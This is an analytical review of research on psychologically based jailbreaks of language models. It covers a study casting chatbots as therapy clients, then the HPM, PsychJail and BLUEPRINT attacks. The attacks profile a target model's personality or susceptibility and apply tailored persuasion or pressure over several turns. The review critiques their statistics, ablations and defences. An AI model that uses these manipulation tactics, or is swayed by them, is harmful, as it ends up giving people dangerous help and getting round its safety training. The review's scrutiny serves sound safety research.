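These correlations are across runs of the same model under different settings. To pick a tactic for a particular model, an attacker also needs to know how that model differs from others. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) covers 25 models and four traits. Its scenarios were based on the questionnaire statements, and people checked that the two matched, but the models' self-descriptions still predicted their choices poorly. None of these studies measured compliance with harmful requests, so even a strong result would have been limited evidence about jailbreaks without a further test.

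### Chatbots as therapy clients

Khadangi, Marxen and colleagues cast ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini as psychotherapy clients in *When AI Takes the Couch* (2025, revised July 2026). A researcher playing the therapist asked open questions from a clinical list about early years, relationships, work and failure, and offered reassurance. The chatbots then answered about 20 psychological questionnaires while still in the role of client.

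Gemini's account was the darkest. It described pre-training as "waking up in a room where a billion televisions are on at once" and compared reinforcement learning from human feedback to strict parents. It called red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, "gaslighting on an industrial scale". Grok wrote of "invisible walls" and a caution left by its later training. ChatGPT's account was more guarded and focused on the strain of having to both help people and refuse them. None of the prompts had suggested that training was traumatic. Claude repeatedly declined the role and said it had no feelings to report.

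The questionnaire scores depended heavily on whether the questions were given separately or together. On the GAD-7, a seven-question screening test for anxiety that runs from 0 to 21, ChatGPT in its longest reasoning mode scored 12 when the questions came one at a time and 0 when they came all at once. On a worry questionnaire, its score fell from the highest possible to the lowest with the same change. When given a complete questionnaire, ChatGPT and Grok often identified it and gave healthy-looking answers. Gemini often identified it too, but still gave answers that indicated symptoms. Its Pro version scored 15 on the GAD-7 with separate questions and 19 with the full list.

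Khadangi and colleagues then ran 525 controlled sessions to find out what the stories depended on. They coded the answers for 11 themes, including constraint, evaluation, shame and fear of replacement. First answers contained an average of 2.33 themes whether or not the session was going to keep its history, so the themes did not need a long conversation to appear. Keeping the history made them more frequent as the session went on, whereas they became less frequent over a series of fresh chats. Telling the model that its emotional account was wrong did not detectably reduce the themes.

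Interview style had a much larger effect on the anxiety scores. Each of four styles had 25 sessions, with the GAD-7 at the end:

| Interview style | Average GAD-7 score | Sessions in the moderate or severe human range |
|---|---:|---:|
| Warm and supportive | 13.1 | 80% |
| Cognitive therapy, reframing each answer | 14.0 | 96% |
| Neutral | 0.04 | 0% |
| Declining emotional involvement | 0.00 | 0% |

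The models named the test correctly in all 100 sessions, so recognition alone cannot explain the difference. One session in the last group gave no scores.

Khadangi and colleagues conclude that the models have a stable "alignment conflict schema", a recurring pattern of output about training, evaluation and constraint. They do not claim that the models suffer. The pattern does recur, but it has a simpler explanation than a lasting psychological trait. A chatbot asked about its past has little to describe apart from its training, testing and rules, and the text it learned from contains many examples of how therapy clients talk. Similarly, a model asked to retell *Hamlet* in 25 new sessions would include a ghost and a murdered father every time, but this would reveal nothing about the model's own attitude to revenge.

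The coding also counted plain references to training and limits as themes. When the researchers required an unemotional account in the third person, shame disappeared from all 175 answers, yet the overall theme score barely changed. The stable score therefore largely reflected the subject matter, while the apparent distress depended on the framing. A lasting tendency to anxiety should leave some trace in a neutral interview, but the average score there was almost zero.

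The paper's subtitle refers to "psychometric jailbreaks", but the controlled sessions did not test whether warmth made the models supply harmful content. The sessions included unrelated tasks, such as recipes and factual questions, and the models completed 86% of them. Khadangi and colleagues leave for future work whether the stories predict refusals or errors. The therapy study shows consistent themes and changeable symptom scores, but it does not show that either is linked to safety behaviour.

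### Testing for a cause

To show that a trait causes a behaviour, a researcher would have to change the trait, keep everything else the same and see whether the behaviour changed. The questionnaire studies come closest to this when they assign a model a persona. Han and colleagues instructed models to be agreeable, and the models' self-reported agreeableness rose sharply. Their sycophancy showed little or no consistent change, though the result varied somewhat with the persona's wording. Kocielnik and colleagues assigned models 30 detailed characters. The models described themselves more consistently across conversations, but no model that had lost the link between its answers and its behaviour regained it.

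Serapio-García and colleagues found that assigned traits changed what models wrote in social media posts. But telling a model to adopt a persona is almost a direct request to write in character, so this is an easier test than resisting a user's opinion. Even a large effect would leave the cause uncertain, because the instruction could change the questionnaire answers and the behaviour separately, without any trait connecting them. Sofroniew and colleagues came closer to the right design in their work on emotion patterns inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, where they altered the network's activity and saw its choices change. But they studied representations of emotions, and did not show that a personality questionnaire measures anything similar. None of these experiments shows that a personality trait caused the behaviour.

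A profile-first attack such as HPM could work even if the cause is unknown. A more serious problem for profiling is that the questions could create the weakness they appear to discover. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked to evaluate a way of behaving tend to adopt it, even without being told to. An experimenter could test for this by profiling the model in one conversation and applying the pressure in another. If the profile still helped, it would reflect something about the model that persists across conversations.

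## Human-like Psychological Manipulation: a method that profiles the model first

Human-like Psychological Manipulation (HPM) is a jailbreak method that tries to exploit the target model's personality profile. Liu and Lin of Shanghai Jiao Tong University published it in December 2025. The attacker asks the model some harmless questions, chooses a form of pressure to suit the answers, and then applies it over several turns. HPM obtained harmful replies to about nine in ten test requests on models that are old by the standards of late 2026, but the evidence that the profile was responsible for this result is much weaker.

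### Why human-like training might create a weakness

Like Meincke and colleagues, Liu and Lin think that models learn habits such as deference to authority from human writing, and that later training strengthens these habits by rewarding replies that suit the social situation. The training that makes a model pleasant to talk to would then also make it easier to manipulate, which Liu and Lin call the "alignment paradox". The central trait in this paradox is "anthropomorphic consistency", the ability to simulate how people behave with one another.

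The theory also gives a role to personas. Companies usually deploy a chatbot with instructions about its character, and Liu and Lin think these instructions determine which kind of person the model imitates, including that person's weak points. Pressure that matches the persona works because refusing would mean breaking character. If C is the persona, S the form of pressure and x the harmful request, the attack succeeds when

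P(complies | C, S, x) > P(refuses | C, S, x)

This inequality means only that compliance has become more likely than refusal. It would hold equally well for a jailbreak made of gibberish, so it doesn't explain why the model complies. To test the theory, a researcher would have to give otherwise identical models different amounts of human-like training and compare how often they complied.

Liu and Lin compared models of different sizes. HPM succeeded on 96.0%, 95.4% and 96.3% of requests against the 7, 14 and 32 billion parameter versions of Qwen2.5. Against GLM, another open model family, its success rate rose from 92.5% at 9 billion parameters to 94.0% at 32 billion. Liu and Lin call this "inverse scaling" and suggest that larger models are better at taking on a persona. But a rate near 95% on 100 requests has a margin of error of about four points, so these figures show no clear trend.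 Larger size seems to have given little protection within this range.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, came closer to testing the theory. They took 3,667 message pairs from real chatbot conversations, rewrote the chatbot's replies in a warmer tone with the same content, and trained five models on the result. The warm models' error rates on factual and medical questions were an average of 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. When the user also stated a false belief, the gap grew to 11 points. Two models trained on a cold version of the same conversations did about as well as the originals or better, so the warmth seems to have caused the extra errors.

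However, the warm and original models refused plain harmful requests at similar rates. The results support the theory's claim that social training can make a model too agreeable, but give no sign that it weakens refusals. The refusal test included no flattery, threats or other pressure, so a warm model might still be easier to manipulate into a harmful reply. Neither study tested that directly.

### From a profile to a conversation

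In the first stage, the target answers open-ended questions about ordinary situations, such as a disagreement between colleagues. A judge model rates each answer on the Big Five traits from 1 to 5, and the score for a trait is the average of its ratings:

V = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

If five answers receive agreeableness ratings of 5, 4, 5, 4 and 5, the score is 23/5 = 4.6, which is 1.6 above the neutral value of 3. The attacker then selects the trait furthest from 3 in either direction. A score of 1.2 on another trait would be 1.8 below 3, so the attacker would choose that trait over agreeableness.

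This rule doesn't always give an answer. One sample profile in the appendix has scores of 1 for openness and neuroticism and 5 for conscientiousness and agreeableness, so all four are two points from neutral and the formula has no way to break the tie. The final scores may not be simple averages either, because Liu and Lin also ask a judge model to check the ratings for consistency and combine them into a coherent profile. Asking for coherence could make the target look more like a person with a definite character than its answers justify.

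Personality tests may not predict a model's behaviour, and some of these questions also request the behaviour that the judge then scores as a trait. For example, one asks for a detailed project plan, and the judge treats structure and detail as signs of conscientiousness, so a model could score highly just by following the instruction.

The second stage uses a table that Liu and Lin prepared in advance. They gave GPT-4 eleven personas, applied forms of pressure such as gaslighting, peer pressure and guilt to each, and recorded how often each form worked. The attacker looks up the target's most pronounced trait and uses the form of pressure with the highest success rate for that trait. This assumes that a trait GPT-4 acted out on instruction creates the same weakness as a similar trait that another company's model shows by default. Liu and Lin did not test this assumption separately.

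In the last stage, an attacker model breaks the chosen strategy into intermediate goals and writes each message based on the conversation so far. It checks every reply and stops when one counts as a success or it runs out of turns.

### How HPM compared with other attacks

The main experiment used 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public test set. GPT-4o wrote the attacks and a GPT-4 judge scored the replies. The targets were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2 Flash, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3. (The abstract lists GPT-4o as a target, but the main comparison used the smaller GPT-4o mini.)

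Liu and Lin compared HPM with four earlier attacks. AutoDAN uses a search algorithm to find wording that works, and PAIR has an attacker model revise its prompt after each failure. Chain of Attack moves towards the harmful request over several turns while hiding its purpose. The fourth was PAP, the set of persuasion techniques from Zeng and colleagues. For two of the five attacks, the printed average doesn't match the scores listed beside it:

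| Attack | Printed average (%) | Average of the five listed scores (%) |
|---|---:|---:|
| AutoDAN | 40.84 | 40.84 |
| PAIR | 55.12 | 55.12 |
| Chain of Attack | 72.90 | 72.90 |
| PAP | 87.42 | 85.66 |
| HPM | 88.10 | 89.86 |

The mistakes in the printed figures understate HPM's average lead over PAP, which is 4.2 points rather than 0.7. HPM came first on all five targets, leading PAP by 2.6 to 6.2 points. With only 100 requests, a lead of that size on one target could easily be due to chance. Leading on all five is better evidence, although the comparisons are not independent because they used the same requests.

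Even if HPM's lead is real, it may not come from psychology. HPM counts as successful if any reply in the conversation passes the judge, so every extra turn gives it another chance. Liu and Lin don't report the turn limit or how many tries each attack had. Chouldechova and colleagues show how much the number of tries can matter. They use a published comparison of two other attacks with success rates of 89% and 31%, in which the first had 392 replies to choose from for each request and the second had one.

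The choice of judge could also explain a four-point gap. *MultiBreak* (2026) used two judges to score its own collection of multi-turn jailbreaks and four older ones. Its collection usually scored highest with both, but the ranking of the older collections depended on the judge. The HPM experiment used only one judge to decide whether attacks succeeded. Models from the GPT-4 family also wrote the attacks, rated the personality answers and supplied the table of weaknesses, so any peculiarity of that family could affect several stages of the experiment.

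Some of the figures are hard to reconcile with the stated design. In a further test, Liu and Lin gave three of the targets six different personas and reported averages over three runs. An average of three runs on 100 requests has to end in .0, .3 or .7 when rounded to one decimal place, but 15 of the 18 averages for HPM do not. Those 15 could still be correct if some requests were left out or repeated, but Liu and Lin mention neither. This discrepancy and the wrong averages in the main comparison are reasons not to give much weight to differences of a few points.

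### How much the profile contributed

The main evidence for profiling comes from an ablation. Liu and Lin set up three personas (a sycophant, an anxious perfectionist and a manipulative "Machiavellian") and compared the full method with versions that lacked one part. Averaged over the personas, the full method succeeded on 88% of requests. The rate was 73% without planning, when the attacker used fixed templates, and 53% without profiling. AutoDAN succeeded on about 39%.

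Profiling appeared to add 35 points and planning only 15, but the 53% result without profiling probably reflects the replacement strategy more than the need for profiling. PAP does no profiling, and it did far better than 53% on the same three personas. In the separate persona test, PAP averaged 85.6% on GPT-4o mini, 77.3% on Gemini 2 Flash and 88.6% on DeepSeek-V3, compared with 91.0%, 81.3% and 97.2% for HPM. *PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes PAP as a set of static templates, which cannot react to the target's replies.

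The size of the ablation effect depends on what replaces the profile. Let W(s, c) be the success rate of strategy s on persona c. An attacker without a profile could simply use whichever strategy works best on average, so the real gain from profiling is

average over c of [ max over s of W(s, c) ] − max over s of [ average over c of W(s, c) ]

In an invented case with two personas and three strategies, the strategies succeed on 90%, 85% and 10% of requests against the first persona, and on 10%, 85% and 90% against the second. An attacker with a perfect profile always picks the best strategy and succeeds 90% of the time. This is only five points better than always using the second strategy, which succeeds 85% of the time. Comparing the profile with random choice, which succeeds about 62% of the time, exaggerates its benefit to 28 points.

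Liu and Lin replaced the profile with "random/fixed strategies". Elsewhere they say this version used "generic psychological templates", so it may not have kept the full planning stage. If it didn't, the 35 points would include some of the effect of planning. A better control would keep the planner and always use the strategy with the best average result. Another would deliberately give the attacker the wrong profile and measure how far the success rate fell.

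The persona test offers some evidence for profiling. HPM beat PAP by 3.5 to 14.0 points on the Machiavellian, but by only 1.4 to 2.4 points on the sycophant, which almost any persuasion might work on. We would expect this difference if general persuasion suits some characters badly and a profile helps the attacker avoid the mismatch. It could also be a ceiling effect, since PAP already succeeded on 88% to 97% of requests against the sycophant, leaving HPM little room to improve. HPM also differs from PAP in ways other than profiling, because it plans a conversation and adapts to the replies.

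A larger problem is that the experimenters chose these personas. As in the questionnaire studies, success shows that profiling can detect a persona the model was told to adopt, but not that it can find a weakness in an ordinary chatbot.

The paper does not report a profile for any unmodified model. Its appendix contains the types of questions, the scoring rules and an invented sample profile, but no scores for GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 or any of the other targets. Most chatbots are trained to be friendly, orderly and calm, so all five targets may have had the same most pronounced trait. If so, the table would have given the same form of pressure for each, and the profiling stage would have made no difference to the main results. Readers could check this if the paper reported the five profiles and the strategies chosen from them.

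Liu and Lin later contributed to the survey by Li and colleagues, which doesn't cite HPM and attributes the success of multi-turn attacks mainly to how they organise a harmful aim across turns. This isn't a retraction, but it leaves the ablation on imposed personas as the main support for the idea that the profile matters.

### The Policy Corruption Score

Liu and Lin also tested whether HPM changes a model more deeply than a single harmful reply would show. Their Policy Corruption Score uses 140 questions, 20 for each of seven qualities: compliance, trustfulness, recklessness, violation of the harm principle, drift in values, self-doubt and confusion. GPT-4 generated the questions, and a GPT-4 judge rated the target's answers. According to the paper, the scale runs from 0 (no sign of the quality) to 5 (an unmistakable sign), but the judge's instructions in the appendix use a scale from 1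 to 10. Liu and Lin do not explain how scores on one scale convert to the other.

Averaged over the seven qualities, HPM scored 3.1 on GPT-4o mini, 3.3 on Gemini 2 Flash and 3.8 on DeepSeek-V3. PAP, the second-highest attack, scored 1.8, 1.9 and 2.2. The gap in success rates was much narrower. Liu and Lin conclude that HPM "rewrites" the model's "operational morality" and makes it doubt its safety training.

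The results include no scores for an unattacked model, so readers can't tell how much of the 3.8 was there before the attack. This is a serious omission because some of the sample questions could make even an unattacked model look manipulated. One self-doubt question tells the model that it may be wrong about a piece of health guidance because the user has read conflicting information, and a careful model might well admit some uncertainty. A confusion question asks for an academic argument that supports both sides of a dispute without settling it, and a model that did as asked could look inconsistent. A question meant to detect a drift in values asks for psychological tactics to use in a negotiation, which a helpful model might supply without being attacked.

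HPM may have scored higher than PAP because of the length and content of the conversation. A missing control can't explain the difference if both attacks were tested with the same questions. An attack can affect later answers only through the transcript, and HPM leaves several turns of pressure and concessions there, while PAP normally leaves a single persuasive message. A model that continues the conversation in the same spirit will sound more compliant and less confident after HPM. The score may therefore measure how strongly the transcript affects the next answer, which is useful to know but wouldn't show that the model's values had changed.

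Text alone can't show what happened inside the model. If a model writes that its safety rules may have been mistaken, it might be staying in character, agreeing with the user out of habit, or following a pattern of earlier concessions. The conversation might also have actually weakened an internal representation of its rules. Any of these could produce the same sentence, and the judge is given only the text. *Profiling the Irrational Agent* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) makes the same general point about multi-turn jailbreaks, that different hidden mechanisms can lead to the same outcome.

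Researchers could test some of these explanations because the weights of Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3 are public. They could record a model's internal activity during an HPM conversation and compare it with the activity during an openly fictional role-play that contains the same words of doubt. If the two looked alike, acting would be a good explanation. If not, the researchers could alter the activity that differed and see whether the model began refusing again, much as Sofroniew and colleagues altered emotion patterns in Claude. Liu and Lin studied only the models' replies, even for these two models.

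The researchers also tried other attacker models, judging the results by the Policy Corruption Score. DeepSeek-V3 scored 4.5 for compliance when GPT-4o mini was the attacker, compared with 4.12 in the main results, which used the larger GPT-4o. They take this as a sign that the weakness lies in the target and that even a small attacker can exploit it. The effect was noticeably weaker when Qwen3 attacked GPT-4o mini, which they attribute to Qwen3 carrying out the attack poorly. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate the attacker's skill from the target's weakness.

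Liu and Lin acknowledge two main limitations. The Big Five is a working approximation, and models may have weaknesses that human personality traits don't capture. With commercial models, they also can't tell whether the model's own training failed or the company's external filters failed to catch the request. The second limitation directly weakens their conclusion about internal states, because a reply that gets past a filter is not evidence that the model has changed.

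### Defences tested against HPM

Liu and Lin tested four defences that add protective text to the model's input. Self-Reminder and Goal Prioritization add plain instructions to put safety first. PAT and RPO use an algorithm to search for text that makes known attacks fail.

| Defence | Average success rate of HPM (%) |
|---|---:|
| None | 89.34 |
| RPO | 88.10 |
| PAT | 87.96 |
| Self-Reminder | 83.38 |
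| Goal Prioritization | 82.70 |

Even the best defence lowered the success rate by less than seven points. The plain instructions did better than the optimised text of PAT and RPO, which Liu and Lin say had adapted too closely to older kinds of attack.

The undefended average is also inconsistent with the main comparison. It uses a success rate of 86.9% for GPT-4o mini, but HPM scored 89.5% on that model in the main comparison. PAP scored 86.9% there, so the number may have been copied from the wrong row. Using 89.5% would raise the undefended average to 89.9% and the benefit of Goal Prioritization to 7.2 points. HPM's headline average of 88.10% also equals its average against RPO. None of this changes the conclusion that the four defences did little.

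Liu and Lin also argue that filters for harmful keywords or strange strings of text are largely obsolete against attacks like HPM, and that defenders need to monitor how a conversation develops. They tested neither kind of safeguard. A filter on the model's replies might have caught many of the harmful answers however the attacker obtained them, and a conversation-level monitor might have detected the growing pressure before the final request.

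Liu and Lin did test models with web search or step-by-step reasoning, but their interpretation of the results seems too pessimistic. HPM succeeded on 77.5% of requests against DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, compared with 96.8% against DeepSeek-V3. They emphasise that the rate was still high and that the extra reasoning steps sometimes produced justifications for complying. Both points are fair, but a drop of 19 points is nearly three times the average benefit of the best added instruction. The two DeepSeek models also differ in their training, so the improvement may not come from the reasoning.

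## PsychJail and BLUEPRINT: do models differ in what persuades them?

HPM questions its target before attacking. Two attacks from 2026 instead infer a vulnerability profile from the attack itself, by recording which techniques the attacker was using when the target complied. Feng and colleagues, of China's Academy of Military Sciences, introduced PsychJail in August, and *Before the Script, Set the Stage* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduced BLUEPRINT in September. Both measure compliance with harmful requests directly, so they don't rely on personality scores, which are only weakly linked to behaviour. However, it is hard to separate the target's weaknesses from the attacker's habits and the difficulty of each request.

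Models can differ without having useful profiles. Suppose one technique succeeds on 80% of requests against model A and 40% against model B, while another succeeds on 60% and 20%. Model B is much harder to persuade, but the first technique is the better choice against both. The success rate of technique c against model m can be written as

S(m, c) = overall average + a_m + b_c + d_mc

Here a_m is how far the model is from average, b_c is how far the technique is from average, and d_mc, the interaction, is whatever remains. In the example, d is zero everywhere. Models differ in what persuades them when d is large. A profile helps an attacker only if d is large enough to change which technique works best.

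### What PsychJail adds to an ordinary trained attack

PsychJail uses a small attacker model that learns by trial and error. At each turn it writes a private analysis of the target's last reply, names a persuasion technique and writes a message. The target sees only the message. The techniques are the 40 that Zeng and colleagues compiled for PAP. The private analysis is based on the Persuasion Knowledge Model, a theory from consumer research that people who recognise a persuasion attempt reinterpret it and become harder to persuade. A conversation lasts at most five turns, and the attack succeeds if a separate classifier scores any reply above 0.9 for harmfulness.

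PsychJail targeted four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, and succeeded on 87.3% of requests on average. *TROJail* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2025) had already reported 86.2% on the same models and test sets. Its attacker also learned from whole conversations but had no list of persuasion techniques. Even a simpler version of TROJail's training reached 81.4%.

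On these figures, the persuasion vocabulary and everything else new in PsychJail added about one percentage point. Even that gain is doubtful, because the averages give equal weight to test sets of 200, 288 and 55 requests. If every request counts equally, the rates are 87.3% and 86.8%, a difference of about ten requests in 2,172. On Llama, PsychJail then falls slightly behind. Sampling error on a single model is nearly three points either way. Feng and colleagues describe a unified evaluation, but their figures for nine older attacks match those of Xiong and colleagues to two decimal places, so Feng's team seems to have reused the published results.

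They also removed four parts of the training, one at a time, and success against Qwen fell by 3 to 26 points. They take this as support for the psychological design, but none of the four versions removed the persuasion techniques. The closest one dropped the rule that every turn must include a private analysis, and success fell by five points. That rule checked only the format of the analysis, so the result doesn't show that the analyses were right about the target. A better ablation would keep the training the same and replace the 40 techniques with neutral labels.

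PsychJail also makes little use of conversation. Successful attacks took a mean of 1.20 to 1.37 turns, depending on the target, and the median was 1 for all four targets. About three quarters of the successes came on the first message, before the attacker had any replies to analyse. Feng and colleagues intended this and rewarded early success in training. But anything the attacker knew about the target at that point must have come from training, since each attacker in the main results was trained against the model it attacked.

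### Reading a profile from successful attacks

The profiles rest on conditional susceptibility, the share of uses of a technique that succeed. Only uses in conversations that have not yet succeeded count:

conditional susceptibility = (uses of the technique that obtain the first harmful reply) / (all uses of it before any success)

If an attacker uses a technique 50 times in such conversations and 20 of those messages get a harmful reply, the figure is 40%. Dividing by the number of uses matters because a trained attacker uses some techniques more often than others, so a technique could account for half of all successes just because the attacker uses it most of the time.

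PsychJail's attackers used only 27 of the 40 techniques, many of them rarely. Feng and colleagues do not interpret rates based on fewer than 15 uses. Even with 15 uses, the margin of error can be 25 percentage points either way.

They also wanted to know how many techniques work on each model, and for this they used Shannon entropy, a measure of how evenly something is spread. If p(c) is the share of successful attacks in which technique c obtained the first harmful reply, then

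H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

The entropy, H, is 0 bits if one technique accounts for every success, 1 bit if two share them equally and 2 bits if four do. Raising 2 to the power H gives the equivalent number of equally common techniques. The results ranged from 1.08 bits for Gemma to 1.78 for Mistral, equivalent to about 2.1 and 3.4 techniques. Only Gemma's figure clearly differed from the others.

Entropy depends as much on the attacker as on the model, although Feng and colleagues treat it as the breadth of the model's weakness. If all 40 techniques worked perfectly on a model but the attacker always chose the same one, the entropy would be zero even though the model was as weak as possible. Reinforcement learning pushes an attacker towards repeating one technique, because once it finds something that works it has little reason to try anything else. Feng and colleagues themselves point out that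 if the attacker never used a technique, the model has not resisted it.

Conditional susceptibility has a similar problem. The attacker chose when to use each technique, so the rates are observational and may partly reflect which requests each technique was used on. For example, 60 of 100 requests might be so easy that any technique succeeds, while every technique has a 25% chance on each of the other 40. If the attacker always opens with technique A and switches to B when A fails, A succeeds on about 70 of the 100 requests. B is used only on the 30 or so hard requests that remain and succeeds on about a quarter of them. A looks nearly three times as effective as B, although the two are equally good.

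Feng and colleagues acknowledge this problem and add that the choice of technique may depend on the kind of request. Chance differences in training could also make models appear to have different weaknesses, because each model had its own attacker and two attackers might have come to favour different techniques. Training several attackers against the same model would show how much its profile varies from one attacker to another.

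The technique labels seem fairly reliable. Two judge models checked 2,000 of the attackers' messages, and both agreed that the label was correct for 85.7% of them. When the researchers attached false labels to 500 messages, both judges accepted the label only 1.9% of the time. It is less clear which attacks the profiles include, because the main results imply about 511 successes against Mistral but the breakdown by technique counts 383.

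The four models' profiles look more alike than different. Storytelling and logical argument led to most successes on every model. Appeals to commitment and personal relationships accounted for 7.8% of successes on one model and at most 2.5% on each of the others. Feng and colleagues suggest that the models resemble human types, such as a "rationalist" and a "broadly persuadable" character, but call this a conjecture that still needs testing.

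Feng and colleagues claim that the profiles explain how well an attacker trained on one model works on the other three. Attackers trained against Gemma and Llama succeeded on about 84% of requests against other models, while the one trained against Mistral succeeded on only 57%. The researchers say the Mistral attacker had learned to appeal to commitment and relationships, which rarely works on other models. But those appeals produced fewer than one in twelve of its successes, too few to explain most of the gap. Feng and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, which is that an attacker trained against an easy target has less need to learn tactics that work on other models.

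When the researchers replayed successful conversations unchanged against the other three target models, between 41% and 67% succeeded again, depending on the original target. These conversations had already worked once, so they probably include many of the easier requests.

### BLUEPRINT's results on newer models

BLUEPRINT searches for a good combination of techniques separately for each request. It has 18 "influence factors" in five families, which cover legitimacy, personal rapport, pressure, promised benefits and how the message describes the task. A second component invents a setting and a requester and keeps them consistent for up to four turns. A judge model scores each reply from 1 to 5, where 5 means full compliance and is the only score that counts as success. The search uses these scores to choose what to try next.

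Chen and colleagues tested 80 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, on six models. All six date from 2025, so they are newer than PsychJail's targets but no longer the latest. The average success rate was 79.2%:

| Target model | Successes out of 80 | Success rate (%) | 95% interval (%) | Best rival attack (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 80 | 100.0 | 95.4–100.0 | 95.0 |
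| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 | 100.0 | 95.4–100.0 | 90.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79 | 98.8 | 93.3–99.8 | 91.2 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 75.0 | 64.5–83.2 | 47.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 47 | 58.8 | 47.8–68.9 | 23.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 34 | 42.5 | 32.3–53.4 | 52.5 |

BLUEPRINT came first on every model except GPT-OSS-120B, and its lead on GPT-5.1 is large. Two attacks beat it on GPT-OSS-120B, and the stronger one disguises a request as code to complete, which has little to do with persuasion.

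Chen and colleagues also say that BLUEPRINT needs the fewest queries to the target, with an average of 2.46, but another attack in the same comparison averaged 2.00. More importantly, the 2.46 covers only the conversation that the search finally selected. The search could try up to 24 conversations per request, each with up to four turns, for a maximum of 96 messages. On GLM-4.7, it tried an average of 9.1 conversations. At least one rival's figure seems to include its whole search, since the comparison lists exactly 90 queries for an attack that never succeeded on GPT-5.1. A failed BLUEPRINT attack counts as four queries at most.

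The search also makes the success rate hard to interpret, because repeated tries inflate it. If the 24 tries were independent and the requests equally hard, a 3.6% chance of success per conversation would be enough to produce the 58.8% rate. The comparison doesn't include plain requests tried 24 times each, which would show how much the influence factors add beyond repeated tries.

### One model as attacker and judge

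DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote BLUEPRINT's messages and scored the replies, and it was also one of the six targets. Chouldechova and colleagues cite evidence that judge models favour their own output and recommend reporting a judge's accuracy separately for each target and each attack. A search makes judging errors more serious because it stops at the first top score. If the judge wrongly scored 2% of failed conversations as 5, a set of 24 independent failures would include at least one false success 38% of the time.

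Chen and colleagues checked the scores more thoroughly than most researchers in this field. Six judge models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, rescored 477 of the 480 final replies without seeing the conversations or the original scores. Each judge gave a 5 to between 48.7% and 71.1% of the replies. DeepSeek-V3.2 gave a 5 to 54.1%, compared with 79.2% during the attacks.

Chen and colleagues warn against comparing these figures with the main results, because the original scores also guided the search. That is a good reason not to treat 54.1% as the corrected success rate. But the six judges scored the same replies, and even the most lenient of them gave fewer top scores than the original judging. We would expect some of this drop when a search stops at a high score. If scores vary a little by chance, the search will tend to keep replies that scored high by luck, and those replies will tend to score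 lower when judged again.

Five human annotators scored a smaller sample of 47 replies from 1 to 5 and separately judged whether each one gave substantive harmful help. They judged a reply safe 142 times, never scoring it 5 and scoring it 4 only twice. They judged a reply harmful 92 times, scoring it 5 less than half of the time but 4 or 5 in 79% of cases. A score of 5 is therefore a strict test, and many replies that score lower are still harmful.

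With 4 as the threshold, the six judge models counted between 64.6% and 81.7% of the final replies as successes, a range that includes the headline figure of 79.2%. That figure may be a reasonable estimate of how often BLUEPRINT obtained harmful help, but it probably overstates how often the target complied in full. All six judges also rated the same three models as more vulnerable and the same three as more resistant, so this division does not depend on the choice of judge.

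### BLUEPRINT's profiles and ablations

On three of the targets almost every attack succeeded, which left too few failures to show what made a difference. An attacker would have little use for a profile of those models anyway. Chen and colleagues therefore profiled only GLM-4.7, GPT-5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B. For each family of factors f and turn k, they calculated

Δ(f, k) = P(success | f used at turn k) − P(success | f not used at turn k)

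where success means that the conversation eventually succeeded. The differences ranged from −41 to +37 points, and some families had a positive association on one model and a negative one on another. This looks like the interaction that a vulnerability profile needs.

However, the samples are very small. If 80 conversations divide evenly into those that used a family and those that didn't, and about half succeed, the difference has a margin of error of about 22 points. Most of the differences that Chen and colleagues highlight at the first two turns are smaller than that. Later turns include fewer conversations, because the successful ones have already stopped. With three models, five families and four turns, there are up to 60 differences to choose from, and about three would pass the usual significance test by chance.

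These profiles are observational too. Conversations that eventually succeeded scored 0.64 to 1.58 points higher on the first turn than those that failed, whichever family the attacker opened with. Chen and colleagues infer that the associations partly reflect how hard each request was, and describe their findings as "behavioral rather than causal".

The ablations are better evidence because the researchers chose which factors to remove. They ran the ablations only on GLM-4.7, with the same 80 requests. Removing the factors that describe the task lowered success from 75.0% to 56.2%, and removing promised benefits lowered it to 57.5%. Removing any one of the other three families left success between 71.2% and 77.5%, too close to the full method's 75.0% to rule out chance. Those three families contain most of the tactics people usually associate with manipulation, such as claiming authority,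 building rapport and creating urgency.

The ablations also contradict part of the observational profile. Two families had associations of more than 30 points with success on GLM-4.7 late in the conversation, but removing one lowered success by only 3.8 points and removing the other raised it by 2.5. This may be because the search can replace a missing family with another that has a similar effect. In that case, an ablation shows whether the attacker needs a family, not how well it works. Even so, an attacker could not have relied on the profile to identify which families were essential.

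Removing the invented setting lowered the success rate to 68.8%, a loss of five requests out of 80. This is weak support for the claim in the paper's subtitle that the setting "amplifies" persuasion. Removing only one of the setting's three parts made no clear difference either, although traces of the missing part often reappeared in the text BLUEPRINT generated.

The defence tests also used only GLM-4.7. A filter for improbable text blocked nothing, because BLUEPRINT writes fluent prose. Rewording each message before the target read it raised the attack's success rate from 70.0% to 76.8%, while a moderation model blocked six messages and lowered the rate to 67.5%. Neither change is clearly larger than chance. The undefended rate was five points below the one in the main experiment, and 76.8% is not a possible result with 80 requests, so some requests must be missing from the rewording test.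 All three defences handle each message separately, and Chen and colleagues argue that defenders should track how the requests develop across turns.

### Whether the profiles agree

PsychJail and BLUEPRINT profile no models in common, so neither can confirm the other's profiles. They also divide persuasion differently, with PsychJail assigning one technique to each message and BLUEPRINT able to combine several factors.

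Where we can compare PsychJail and BLUEPRINT, they agree mostly on what models have in common. In PsychJail, stories and arguments accounted for most of the persuasion on all four models, and personal relationships for little. In BLUEPRINT's ablations, the description of the task mattered more than rapport or pressure. Both results fit the idea that persuasion often works by changing what a request appears to be. The agreement is only rough, since the BLUEPRINT result comes from one model.

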